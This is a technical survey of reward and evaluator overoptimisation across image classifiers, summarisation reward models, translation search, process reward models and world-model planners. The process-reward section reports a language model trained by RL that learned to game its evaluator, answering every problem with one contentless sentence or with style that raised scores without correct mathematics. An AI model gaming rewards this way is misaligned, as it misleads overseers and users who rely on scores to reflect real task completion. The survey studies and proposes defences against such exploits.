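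### When the search produces a recognisable object

Designers can change what the highest-scoring image looks like by training the classifier differently. In *adversarial training*, they repeatedly search for the small change to a training image that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier, this is the same as subtracting *εmn* from the right answer's score during training, which is 5.9 points in the numerical example above. A classifier that relied on a vast number of faint cues would do badly after this subtraction, so training favours fewer, stronger ones.

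In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradient ascent to find images that a classifier trained in this way would score highly for a given class. They started from a blurry random image with roughly the right colours for the class and searched within a fixed distance of it. The results were recognisable animals and objects, even though the classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photos correctly and had never been trained to generate images.

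Faint, scattered changes no longer raise the score much, so the search has to make changes that people can see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives an example from Madry and colleagues, whose search turned a handwritten 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, found that a robust classifier's gradients steer an image generator better than an ordinary classifier's.

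The images still exploited an evaluator to some extent. They scored better than images from BigGAN, the leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score, which depends on another classifier's confidence (259 against 233). But they scored much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often raise other classifiers' confidence too.

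### Summaries and translations

Text evaluators can also reward parts of a text without checking the whole, even though a search over text cannot adjust words by tiny amounts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They optimised language models against an early version with varying strength, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until higher reward-model scores went with lower human preference. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with a model in place of the human judges.

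They also optimised summaries for ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. This fits the idea that an evaluator that checks only fragments is easier to exploit.

When a summary reversed who had done what, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable about length: when people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore be sensitive to important details in ordinary summaries and still have a bias that optimisation can exploit.

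In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a more extreme failure in machine translation. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, and the system searches for the most probable one. A translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so each added word lowers it. If each of 20 words has a probability of one half, the translation's probability is about one in a million. An empty translation with a probability of one in 100,000 would rank higher.

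Translation systems normally use *beam search*, which keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search that is guaranteed to find it. Because adding words can only lower a translation's probability, the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

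For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty German translation. The score on BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had worked only because it was too weak to find the translations the model scored highest. A larger and better model still gave the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

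Banning very short translations did not solve the problem, because the search then tended to choose translations just above the minimum length. But when Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search produce translations of the same length as beam search, the two did equally well. That test covered only the sentences for which the exact search finished in time, roughly half of the total. On those sentences, a bias toward short translations seems to explain nearly all the damage from stronger search.

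### Rewarding the steps of a solution

*Process reward models* score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only its final answer, so they might seem harder to fool. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds under three levels of pressure. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the final estimate is the score. The Qwen model looks for errors, and the solution gets the score of its worst step. All scores run from 0 to 1.

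In the lightest test, which involved no optimisation, Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen but by only 0.15 for Skywork. Deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Solutions often reveal what the question was, which may partly explain these small drops, but the result suggests that the scores depend mostly on how the steps look by themselves. The results for swapping in an unrelated question are unclear, because the paper's text and summary statistics are inconsistent about which model did worse.

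The next test used gradients to find a sequence of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. With the smallest Skywork model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same sequence raised the scores of eight other solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. It didn't correct any of the mathematics, and such sequences were mostly connecting words like "therefore" and formatting.

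The attack barely worked on a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters, where the score of the other solutions rose from 0.32 to 0.38. It failed on Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's scoring rule protected it, because raising the score of one step does not help while another step scores badly. That is plausible, but a better search might have succeeded, since the search against Qwen lowered the score even on the solutions it was optimising for.

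The third test used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with only the evaluator's scores as reward. With the small Skywork model as evaluator, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never went above 4%.

Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's solutions to some new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so by this measure style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. Accuracy hardly improved, so the other 57% may come partly from elaborate arguments that are wrong in any wording, rather than from better reasoning.

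With Qwen as the evaluator, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematics, so it has no mathematical errors. Scoring a solution by its worst step may prevent good-looking steps from making up for a bad one, but it also gives full marks to a response that doesn't attempt the problem.

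These experiments were small, and the language model could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. Correct solutions were therefore very hard for it to find, like the ten-step plan in the toy example. A stronger model might have raised its score partly by solving more problems.

### Exploits that are not local

The empty translation and the one-sentence solution fit the local explanation only loosely, since neither collects cues. They score well because the evaluator penalises faults in the output but does not require it to contain anything. The elaborate Skywork solutions are a different exception, because the exploit can extend over a whole argument that fails even though each step may look reasonable. In these cases, the evaluator's check is local, but the output can be as long and well organised as the generator can make it.

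Adversarial training can also create errors that are not local. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier trained to ignore small changes may ignore some that matter. They altered handwritten digits to resemble other digits, turning an 8 into a 3, for example. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, people saw a different digit in 21% of cases. Robust classifiers gave the same label as the people in fewer than 5% of those cases, and were more vulnerable to this kind of error than ordinary classifiers.

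An evaluator with this fault scores a realistic input wrongly because it misses a difference that people consider decisive. A smile detector, for example, might treat a paralysed face and a happy one as the same. Making an evaluator more robust could therefore reduce adversarial outputs but increase misjudged plans, though Jacobsen and colleagues tested only digits.

People have similar weaknesses. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments in which Gaziv and colleagues searched for small image changes that would alter the decisions of robust classifiers. The changes were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two ImageNet photos. They also affected what people reported seeing when the images appeared for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. So even an evaluator that closely matched human vision would make errors that a search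 could find.

Larger evaluators seem to rely less on local cues. The larger translation model preferred empty translations half as often, and the larger Skywork model mostly withstood the added tokens. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites a vision model with 22 billion parameters that classifies objects by shape in 87% of cases and by texture in the rest, while people use shape in 96%. Another commenter doubts that size alone explains this, because the developers may also have worked to improve the model's score on that test.

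In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would keep producing functions with strange errors that a powerful search could find, and that more computing power would not remove these errors. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that a network with enough capacity and data would probably become robust through adversarial training. The post leans towards Christiano's view because of Gaziv's results. The vision experiments do support his view for small changes to photos, but Yudkowsky had a much broader problem in mind.

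Adversarial training requires the right label for every altered input. For photos, designers can assume that the label stays the same if no pixel changes much. There is no such rule for plans. Moving a decimal point in a prescription may kill the patient, while rewording the whole page may have no effect. Someone would therefore have to work out the outcome of each altered plan separately.

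## Searching for plans with a learned world model

Working out the outcome of each candidate plan by hand is impractical, so many systems predict the outcomes with a world model and choose the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest. These systems can score plans that nobody has tried, but the search can exploit errors in the predictions as well as errors in the score.

### Planning as search

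Many robotics researchers use *latent* world models, which predict compressed descriptions of future images instead of the images themselves. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called its latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The predictor learns from recorded trajectories, which show what followed each action.

The user sets a task by supplying an image of the goal, such as a cube in its target position. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, applies the predictor one action at a time, and measures the squared distance between the final predicted state and the latent state of the goal image. It searches for actions that make this distance, the *predicted cost*, small. The predicted cost is the proxy, and the true objective is for the robot to reach the goal when it carries out the actions.

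A popular search procedure is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which Reuven Rubinstein originally developed to estimate the probabilities of rare events. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences. With typical settings, it then works like this:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from the distribution.
2. Predict where each sequence leads and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
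4. Replace the distribution with one that has the mean and spread of those 30.
5. Repeat until there have been 30 iterations, then return the final mean as the plan.

CEM evaluates only 9,000 sequences, but it is a much stronger search than best-of-9,000 because each iteration samples near the best sequences from the previous one. For a rough comparison, suppose that a plan consists of 50 independent, normally distributed numbers and that its score is their sum. The best of 9,000 random plans would score about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, while CEM's plan would score around 40 above. Real costs don't keep improving like this so far from the average plan, but CEM can reach plans that random sampling would in practice never produce.

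### Early exploits

In an early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on 10,000 randomly played rounds of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived. In early experiments, the controller found tricks that don't work in the real game. It moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rounds, and it could make a newly forming fireball vanish by moving in a certain way.

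Making the simulation more random improved the controller's survival in the real game. With very little randomness, the controller survived for 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps of random play. With much more randomness, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. At the low-randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the score of 2,086 required no clever exploit.

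In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one test, they used gradients to optimise a 30-hour plan for the valves of a simulated chemical reactor. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The reactor exceeded its pressure limit and behaved very differently from what the model had predicted.

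They also compared search methods on a simulated running robot. Gradient-based planning failed completely, while CEM worked fairly well. When they penalised plans unlike the recorded trajectories, the gradient-based planner did at least as well as plain CEM. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the model was already very accurate, and neither method exploited it.

### Longer searches, worse plans

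Some later work also suggested that CEM is fairly robust to model errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found that CEM's plans had almost the same cost in the model as in the simulator on PointMaze, a task in which a ball has to reach a target in a maze.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this more widely by executing CEM's plan after every iteration, always from the same starting position. Their main example was Wall, a task in which an agent has to go through a door into another room. The world model was DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder.

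CEM's plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 (the standard setting) and 28% after 60. Overoptimisation happened within a single search, as the predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 iterations while the true cost, calculated from where the agent ended up, rose after iteration 11.

They also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. The average was 85% at iteration 10 but only 44% at iteration 20. This is probably because the candidates become more alike as the search narrows, so their true costs differ less and the model's errors increasingly determine which ones CEM keeps.

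To compare planners, Tian and colleagues define the *adversarial rate* as the fraction of problems that the final plan fails, among those solved by the plan from at least one iteration. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

The tests covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other latent world models. The MPPI planner averages sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. The Cube and PushT tasks involve moving objects, Reacher involves moving a jointed arm to a target, and TwoRoom is similar to Wall.

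| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
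| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

With DINO-WM, CEM lost half of the solved problems on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze. Strong search therefore causes the failure only if it can reach a failing plan that the model scores better than a working one. The PointMaze result matches what Agrawal and colleagues found there, but the other rows show that their finding does not extend to every task.

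The adversarial rate somewhat overstates the harm from longer searches. It would be positive even if a planner's success on each problem went up and down by chance, because one successful iteration is enough to count a problem as solved. On Cube, CEM lost 16% of the problems it had solved, but its overall success fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%. The drop on Wall is much too large for chance to explain.

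Tian and colleagues traced the exploits on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The world model learned both, so the agent's predicted position moved half as far as it should have. CEM exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

Further training the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 39% to 82% and cut its adversarial rate to 5%. The same extra training on the faulty positions raised success only to 42% on a subset of 50 problems. So the study's most striking CEM failure came mostly from an ordinary data error. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. The mistake can't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, which use different data.

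### Why the failed plans look good

One possible remedy is *clipping*, which limits every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success to 52%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% and success fell slightly, to 61%. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been outside the range before clipping. The model mispredicts what actions there do in combination, even when each one is ordinary.

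Another remedy is to reject plans whose predicted states look unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues tested several *novelty scores* on problems that CEM had already solved, to see whether they could tell later plans that failed from those that still worked. On their measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance from the final predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The predicted cost was also little better than guessing, at 0.51 and 0.55.

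Novelty scores fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look like the goal. In all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube, the final predicted state of a failing plan was as close to the training data as a real image is. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. In another, the robot arm dropped the cube far from its target.

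These plans are adversarial outputs, but they are harder to recognise than images of static. The predicted future looks realistic, and its only flaw is that the planned actions don't lead to it. The proxy score is high only in the prediction, so executing the plan doesn't produce a world that scores well even on the proxy. The agent fails at its task, although the model predicts success with no indication of uncertainty.

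### Checking the actions against the prediction

Unlike an image, a plan comes with the actions that are supposed to produce its predicted states, so a planner can check one against the other. Tian and colleagues do this with a *round-trip check*. They train a small network on real transitions to infer the actions between two consecutive states. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner compares them with the planned actions.

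Suppose, for example, that a plan contains actions adding up to ten units of movement, but the world model predicts a state that real agents reach with only five. The network infers five, and the mismatch makes the plan more expensive. If *ĉ* is the predicted cost and *r* is the average squared mismatch, the planner now minimises

*ĉ* + *λr*,

where *λ* is rescaled at each iteration so that the penalty keeps its influence on the ranking. The planner prefers a working plan to an adversarial one if

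*λ*(*r*(adversarial) − *r*(working)) > *ĉ*(working) − *ĉ*(adversarial).

The check therefore only needs to penalise adversarial plans by more than the world model wrongly favours them, even if it can't identify them reliably.

These world models predict one state for every five actions, so the network infers only the sum of the five. Moving right and then up usually leads to the same place as moving up and then right, so the order can't be recovered from the two states. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a version designed to infer each action did no better than guessing the average. When Tian and colleagues compared individual actions on Wall, as the earlier method ACID does, success rose to 64%, compared with 76% for the sums.

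The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time in these tests. It raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. Stopping CEM at its best iteration would have given only 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube. With MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall, the check raised success from 56% to 94%.

The check did not significantly help the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and it sometimes seemed to do harm. Success fell from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on PushT and from 100% to 92% with DINO-WM on PointMaze. Penalizing mismatches can also rule out good plans, so Tian and colleagues recommend it only for planners with a high adversarial rate.

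The penalty is also a learned score, and stronger search seems to make it less effective. With 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall with the penalty fell from 76% to 65%. That is still much better than the 28% without it, but the penalty only slowed the decline. On Cube, however, success with the penalty rose slightly, to 82%.

In one PushT example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than an expert's actions (4.40 against 4.75), but the plan's largest action was 2.3 times as large as the expert's. Pham and Bera's planner adds a different check by decoding the predicted final state into quantities such as positions and requiring these to match the goal. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but they also replaced CEM with a gradient-based search that starts from a learned guess,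 so the check may explain only part of the gain.

### Training the world model against the search

Designers can train the world model on the kinds of input that the planner exploits, instead of changing the planner. Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for gradient-based planning, which uses gradients to adjust actions, much as a gradient attack adjusts an image's pixels.

*Online world modelling* runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and trains the model on the actual results. *Adversarial world modelling* makes small, harmful changes to the states and actions in recorded trajectories and trains the model to still predict the original next state.

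The table shows success rates over 50 trials per task, with DINO-WM as the starting point and replanning after each step of the plan.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online world modelling | After adversarial world modelling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

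With adversarial training, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the computing time. Adversarial training also improved results on two tasks, pushing a rope and pushing a pile of particles, where gradient-based planning roughly matched CEM. Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the predicted cost changes too erratically as the actions change, so gradient search gets stuck at action sequences that work only in the model. In their view, a lack of relevant data is not necessarily the main problem. Adversarial training made the predicted cost smoother, while online training hardly affected it. However, the online training was a single pass over at most 6,000 trajectories, so more might have helped.

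The success of adversarial training is a little surprising, because the training pairs each altered input with the original next state instead of the true outcome. A slightly different action usually leads to a slightly different state, so the original next state is only approximately correct. That seems to be good enough for small changes, but when Agrawal and colleagues made much larger changes to the states, planning could become considerably worse. Online training always uses the true outcome, but it needs a simulator, which is rarely available for real tasks.

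### What replanning repairs

Most robots replan as they act. In *model predictive control*, the robot executes only the first part of its plan, observes the result and plans again from there. If the model predicted wrongly, the next plan at least starts from the robot's true position.

Replanning can make up for many failed plans. In the standard procedure for Wall, CEM stops after 10 iterations, before its plans deteriorate. Tian and colleagues found that its first plan solved 54% of the problems and that a second plan raised this to 88%, almost the same as the 89% with the round-trip check. Replanning helped less on Cube, where success was 64% with one plan and 70% with two, while adding the check raised it to 81%. A benchmark that reports only the result after replanning can therefore hide how often individual plans fail.

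A second plan can help only if the first one hasn't done lasting damage. Replanning can usually recover a ball that has stopped in the wrong corner of a maze, but it can't restore a glass that a robot has dropped. Replanning can also strengthen the search. Boney and colleagues point out that each new search often starts from the previous solution, which effectively adds iterations. On their running robot, this made the exploitation worse.

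Some failures occur mainly because the goal is further away than the planner looks, rather than because its predictions are wrong. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners that looked five steps ahead on robot tasks that took 16 to 53 steps. Replanning after every step raised success only from 23% to 30%. Looking thirty steps ahead raised success to 36% without replanning and 52% with replanning. When the planner looked five steps ahead but was given intermediate goals five steps away, success reached 76%. These goals came from an expert's solution to the same task, which a robot would not normally have.

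They then replaced the world model with the real simulator, so that every prediction was correct. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead chooses actions that bring it closer to the goal immediately, but many tasks require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping an object. The planner then fails because its score is a poor guide, even when every prediction is correct.

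Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, used CEM with the same settings to plan on TwoRoom and found that the score was misleading. The world model predicted well over much longer periods than the planner needed, but the distance between latent states stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart and began to shrink beyond about 120 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore lower the predicted cost.

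When the goal was a hundred steps away, the planner reached it in 26% of cases. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended up farther from the goal than it had started. Singh then changed only the score, using a small network that estimates how many steps apart two images are, and success rose to 98%. The experiment covered one simple environment, and with another version of the world model, the new score raised success only from 14% to 34%.

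In Singh's failures, the agent could go where it planned, but the score wrongly ranked that place as closer to the goal. These plans were misjudged, though harmless. The agent replanned every 25 steps, which updated its information about where it was, but each new plan used the same faulty score, so it could keep travelling in the wrong direction. If the predictions are good and the score is wrong, replanning can help the agent pursue the wrong outcome more reliably.

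### Choosing among plausible plans

Designers can also limit exploitation by restricting the search to plans from a trained generator. Diffusion planners use a similar idea. A simpler version samples a few plans from the generator and picks one.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh et al., 2026) does this with larger robot models that generate actions together with a video of the expected result. The video often doesn't match the actual result. In one example, the video showed a banana staying near the robot's gripper, but the banana moved away when the robot carried out the actions. The method draws four candidates and scores each on whether the actions are smooth and within the robot's limits, whether they match the motion in the video, and how much progress the video shows.

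On one set of tasks, this raised success from 3 to 12 out of 50 attempts. Choosing only by how well the actions matched the video gave 8 successes, and choosing only by apparent progress gave 10. On a larger benchmark with 2,000 attempts, average success rose only from 75.1% to 78.3%. Choosing among four candidates is a very weak search, so it has few chances to find rare errors.

Alrasheed and colleagues similarly used their world model to choose among eight action sequences from a trained robot policy. With nearby intermediate goals, success rose from 65% to 77%. In a test on seven of the tasks, success peaked at sixteen candidate sequences. On tasks with new objects or movements, where the policy rarely proposed anything useful, success stayed near zero with or without the world model.

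## Guiding a diffusion planner with a classifier

Choosing the best of four or eight finished plans is a weak search. *Classifier guidance* is stronger, because it uses an evaluator's gradient to steer a plan while a diffusion model is still producing it. Image generators used the method first. At each step, a classifier's gradient pushes the half-finished picture towards a class such as "cat" or "boat".

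*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du et al., 2022) applied the method to planning. Strong search often exploits the world model, producing plans that look more like adversarial examples than good plans. Many researchers had settled for simple searches such as CEM for this reason. The paper's system, Diffuser, was designed to avoid these exploits and has no separate search procedure. A single network learns what whole trajectories look like, and planning is almost the same as sampling from it.

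### How Diffuser makes a plan

Diffuser represents a plan as a table of numbers with one column per time step. Each column contains a state, such as the robot's position and speed, and the action taken there. During training, a recorded trajectory τ⁰ is mixed with random noise *ε*:

τⁱ = √αᵢ τ⁰ + √(1 − αᵢ) *ε*.

The trajectory is almost intact when αᵢ is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when αᵢ is close to 0. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, so it can remove noise.

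To plan, Diffuser works like this:

1. Observe the current state and fill the whole table with random noise.
2. Use the network to calculate a slightly less noisy table.
3. Calculate how changing each number would change the evaluator's score, and shift the table in the direction that raises it.
4. Add a little fresh noise, and overwrite the first state with the robot's actual state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.
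6. Execute the first action, then plan again from the new state.

The evaluator is a separate network that learns to predict a trajectory's total reward from a noisy version of it.

In each round of denoising, the network uses only neighbouring time steps, so it can make the position at step 12 fit those at steps 11 and 13 but can't compare the beginning of the plan with the end. Over many rounds, these local corrections spread along the plan and make it coherent. When Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, it could produce V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they crossed. The generator therefore produces plans whose parts fit together, unlike many exploits of image classifiers.

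To reach a goal, Diffuser can fix the first and last states and fill in everything between them, as an image model fills in a missing part of a photo. In three mazes where the goal could be hundreds of steps away, it scored 113.9, 121.5 and 123.0, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score. The MPPI planner scored 33.2, 10.2 and 5.1, even though it used the environment's true rules instead of a learned model.

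The maze plans didn't use a learned evaluator's gradient, so their results, though impressive, don't show that such a gradient is safe to follow. Janner and colleagues did test a learned reward predictor on nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, where Diffuser averaged 77.5, about level with the best earlier method at 78.9.

Diffuser's success doesn't come from unusually accurate predictions either. When Janner and colleagues used it as an ordinary world model inside MPPI, it did no better than random behaviour. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) also reports that Diffuser is less accurate than a Transformer-based planner at predicting far ahead without feedback, and links this to the extra weight diffusion models give to coarse structure. A plan from Diffuser can therefore look coherent but be wrong in its details.

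### What guidance aims for

Let *p*(τ) be the probability that the unguided generator produces plan τ, and *J*(τ) the evaluator's score for it. Guidance aims to draw plans with probability proportional to

*p*(τ) exp(*J*(τ)).

A plan is then likely only if it is reasonably realistic and scores well. Designers set the balance with a *guidance scale* *ω*, which multiplies the evaluator's gradient, so the target becomes roughly *p*(τ) exp(*ωJ*(τ)). At *ω* = 0 the evaluator has no influence. As *ω* grows, the score matters more relative to realism.

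The shift in step 3 occurs because multiplying a normal distribution with variance Σ by an exponential with slope *ωg* moves its mean by *ω*Σ*g* and leaves its shape unchanged. Here *g* is the evaluator's gradient, so each denoising step moves the plan by *ω*Σ*g*.

In the simplest possible example, a plan is a single number τ, which the unguided generator draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is τ itself, and the true value is τ − τ²/4. The two nearly agree for small τ, but the true value peaks at τ = 2 and then falls. Guidance moves the mean of the plans to *ω*, so the expected true value is

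*ω* − (*ω*² + 1)/4.

This is −0.25 without guidance, 0.75 at *ω* = 2 and −1.5 at *ω* = 5, although the average proxy score rises from 0 to 2 to 5. At *ω* = 5, half of the guided plans have a proxy score above 5. The unguided generator produces such a plan about three times in ten million, so an evaluator trained on its plans would have almost no data in that range.

The KL divergence from the unguided generator is *ω*²/2. If *d* is its square root, the gain in true value from guidance is *d*(√2 − *d*/2), which has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-*n* sampling from language models. The gain peaks at a KL divergence of 2 nats and falls to zero at 8. Steering a plan during generation can therefore lead to the same overoptimisation as selecting among finished plans.

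### Where the gradient goes wrong

The single-number example assumes that the evaluator's gradient leads exactly to the intended distribution. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that the usual way of training the evaluator doesn't guarantee this, even with unlimited data.

The difficulty is that the evaluator has to score a plan that is still noisy and could turn into many different finished plans. To reach the target distribution, guidance should follow the gradient of

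log E[exp(*J*(τ⁰)) | τⁱ],

where the average is over the finished plans that the noisy plan τⁱ might become. But an evaluator trained to minimise its squared error learns the plain average, E[*J*(τ⁰) | τⁱ], which is never larger than the exact quantity.

Suppose a half-finished plan is equally likely to end up with a score of 0 or 4. The plain average is 2, while the exact quantity is about 3.3. If *q* is the probability of scoring 4, the plain average rises at a rate of 4 per unit of *q*, whatever *q* is. The exact quantity rises at a rate of 35 when *q* = 0.01, but only 1 when *q* = 0.99. The learned evaluator's guidance is therefore too weak when a high score is unlikely and too strong when it is almost certain.

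Lee and Choi call the length of the difference between the two gradients the *guidance gap*. They state that, for some noisy plans, it is at least

*c*√*d* / √(1 − αᵢ),

where *d* is now the number of values in the plan and *c* does not depend on *d*. The square root arises naturally when errors are spread over the whole plan. An error of 0.1 in each of 100 values has a total length of 1, and the same error in each of 10,000 values has a length of 10. Longer plans and robots with more joints should therefore have larger gaps.

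As worded, the result covers every score that isn't constant, but it has exceptions. If plans are normally distributed and the score is linear, as in the single-number example, the plain average differs from the exact quantity only by a constant, so their gradients are identical and the gap is zero, however many values the plan has. The length of the random noise also grows with √*d*, so a growing gap doesn't prove that longer plans end up relatively further from realistic ones.

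Real evaluators also have errors. An ordinary classifier adds up many faint cues, most of which have little to do with changes that would make sense in a real example. This makes the classifier easy to fool and its gradient a poor guide. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 numbers but realistic plans vary in only 20 independent directions. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, only about 2% of its squared length would lie along those 20. Following it would mostly make the plan less realistic instead of turning it into a different realistic plan.

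Later denoising steps can remove some of this, as they did with the invisible noise in Jeanneret and colleagues' altered faces. But guidance that the denoiser removes is wasted, and raising *ω* to compensate also strengthens whatever the denoiser leaves in.

Training the classifier on noisy plans helps only partly, because a classifier that is insensitive to random noise may still respond strongly to a carefully chosen change. Adversarial training reduces that response, which probably explains why Kawar and colleagues got better guidance from classifiers trained this way.

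### Keeping the plan realistic

Lee and Choi's own remedy, LoMAP, corrects the plan after each guided step, without changing the evaluator or requiring extra training. It first estimates what the plan would look like without noise and finds the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate. It adds noise to these trajectories until they are as noisy as the plan, then finds the main directions in which they vary, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variation. It then removes any part of the plan that lies outside those directions.

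In maze tests, Lee and Choi sampled increasing numbers of plans for each pair of start and goal positions and checked whether any went through a wall. Plain Diffuser produced some impossible plans, especially in the largest maze. LoMAP consistently reduced the share of pairs with such a plan and did better than an earlier correction method, which also made the plans less varied.

Scores improved as well:

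| Task | Planner | Without LoMAP | With LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a fixed goal, average | Diffuser | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Mazes with changing goals, average | Diffuser | 129.4 | 138.9 |
| Walking and running, average | Diffuser | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, average | Diffuser | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, average | Hierarchical Diffuser | 55.3 | 86.7 |

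Hierarchical Diffuser first plans a series of intermediate goals and then plans a short path to each. Without LoMAP, its intermediate goals often led through walls, so the second stage had an impossible task. This may be why LoMAP helped it so much.

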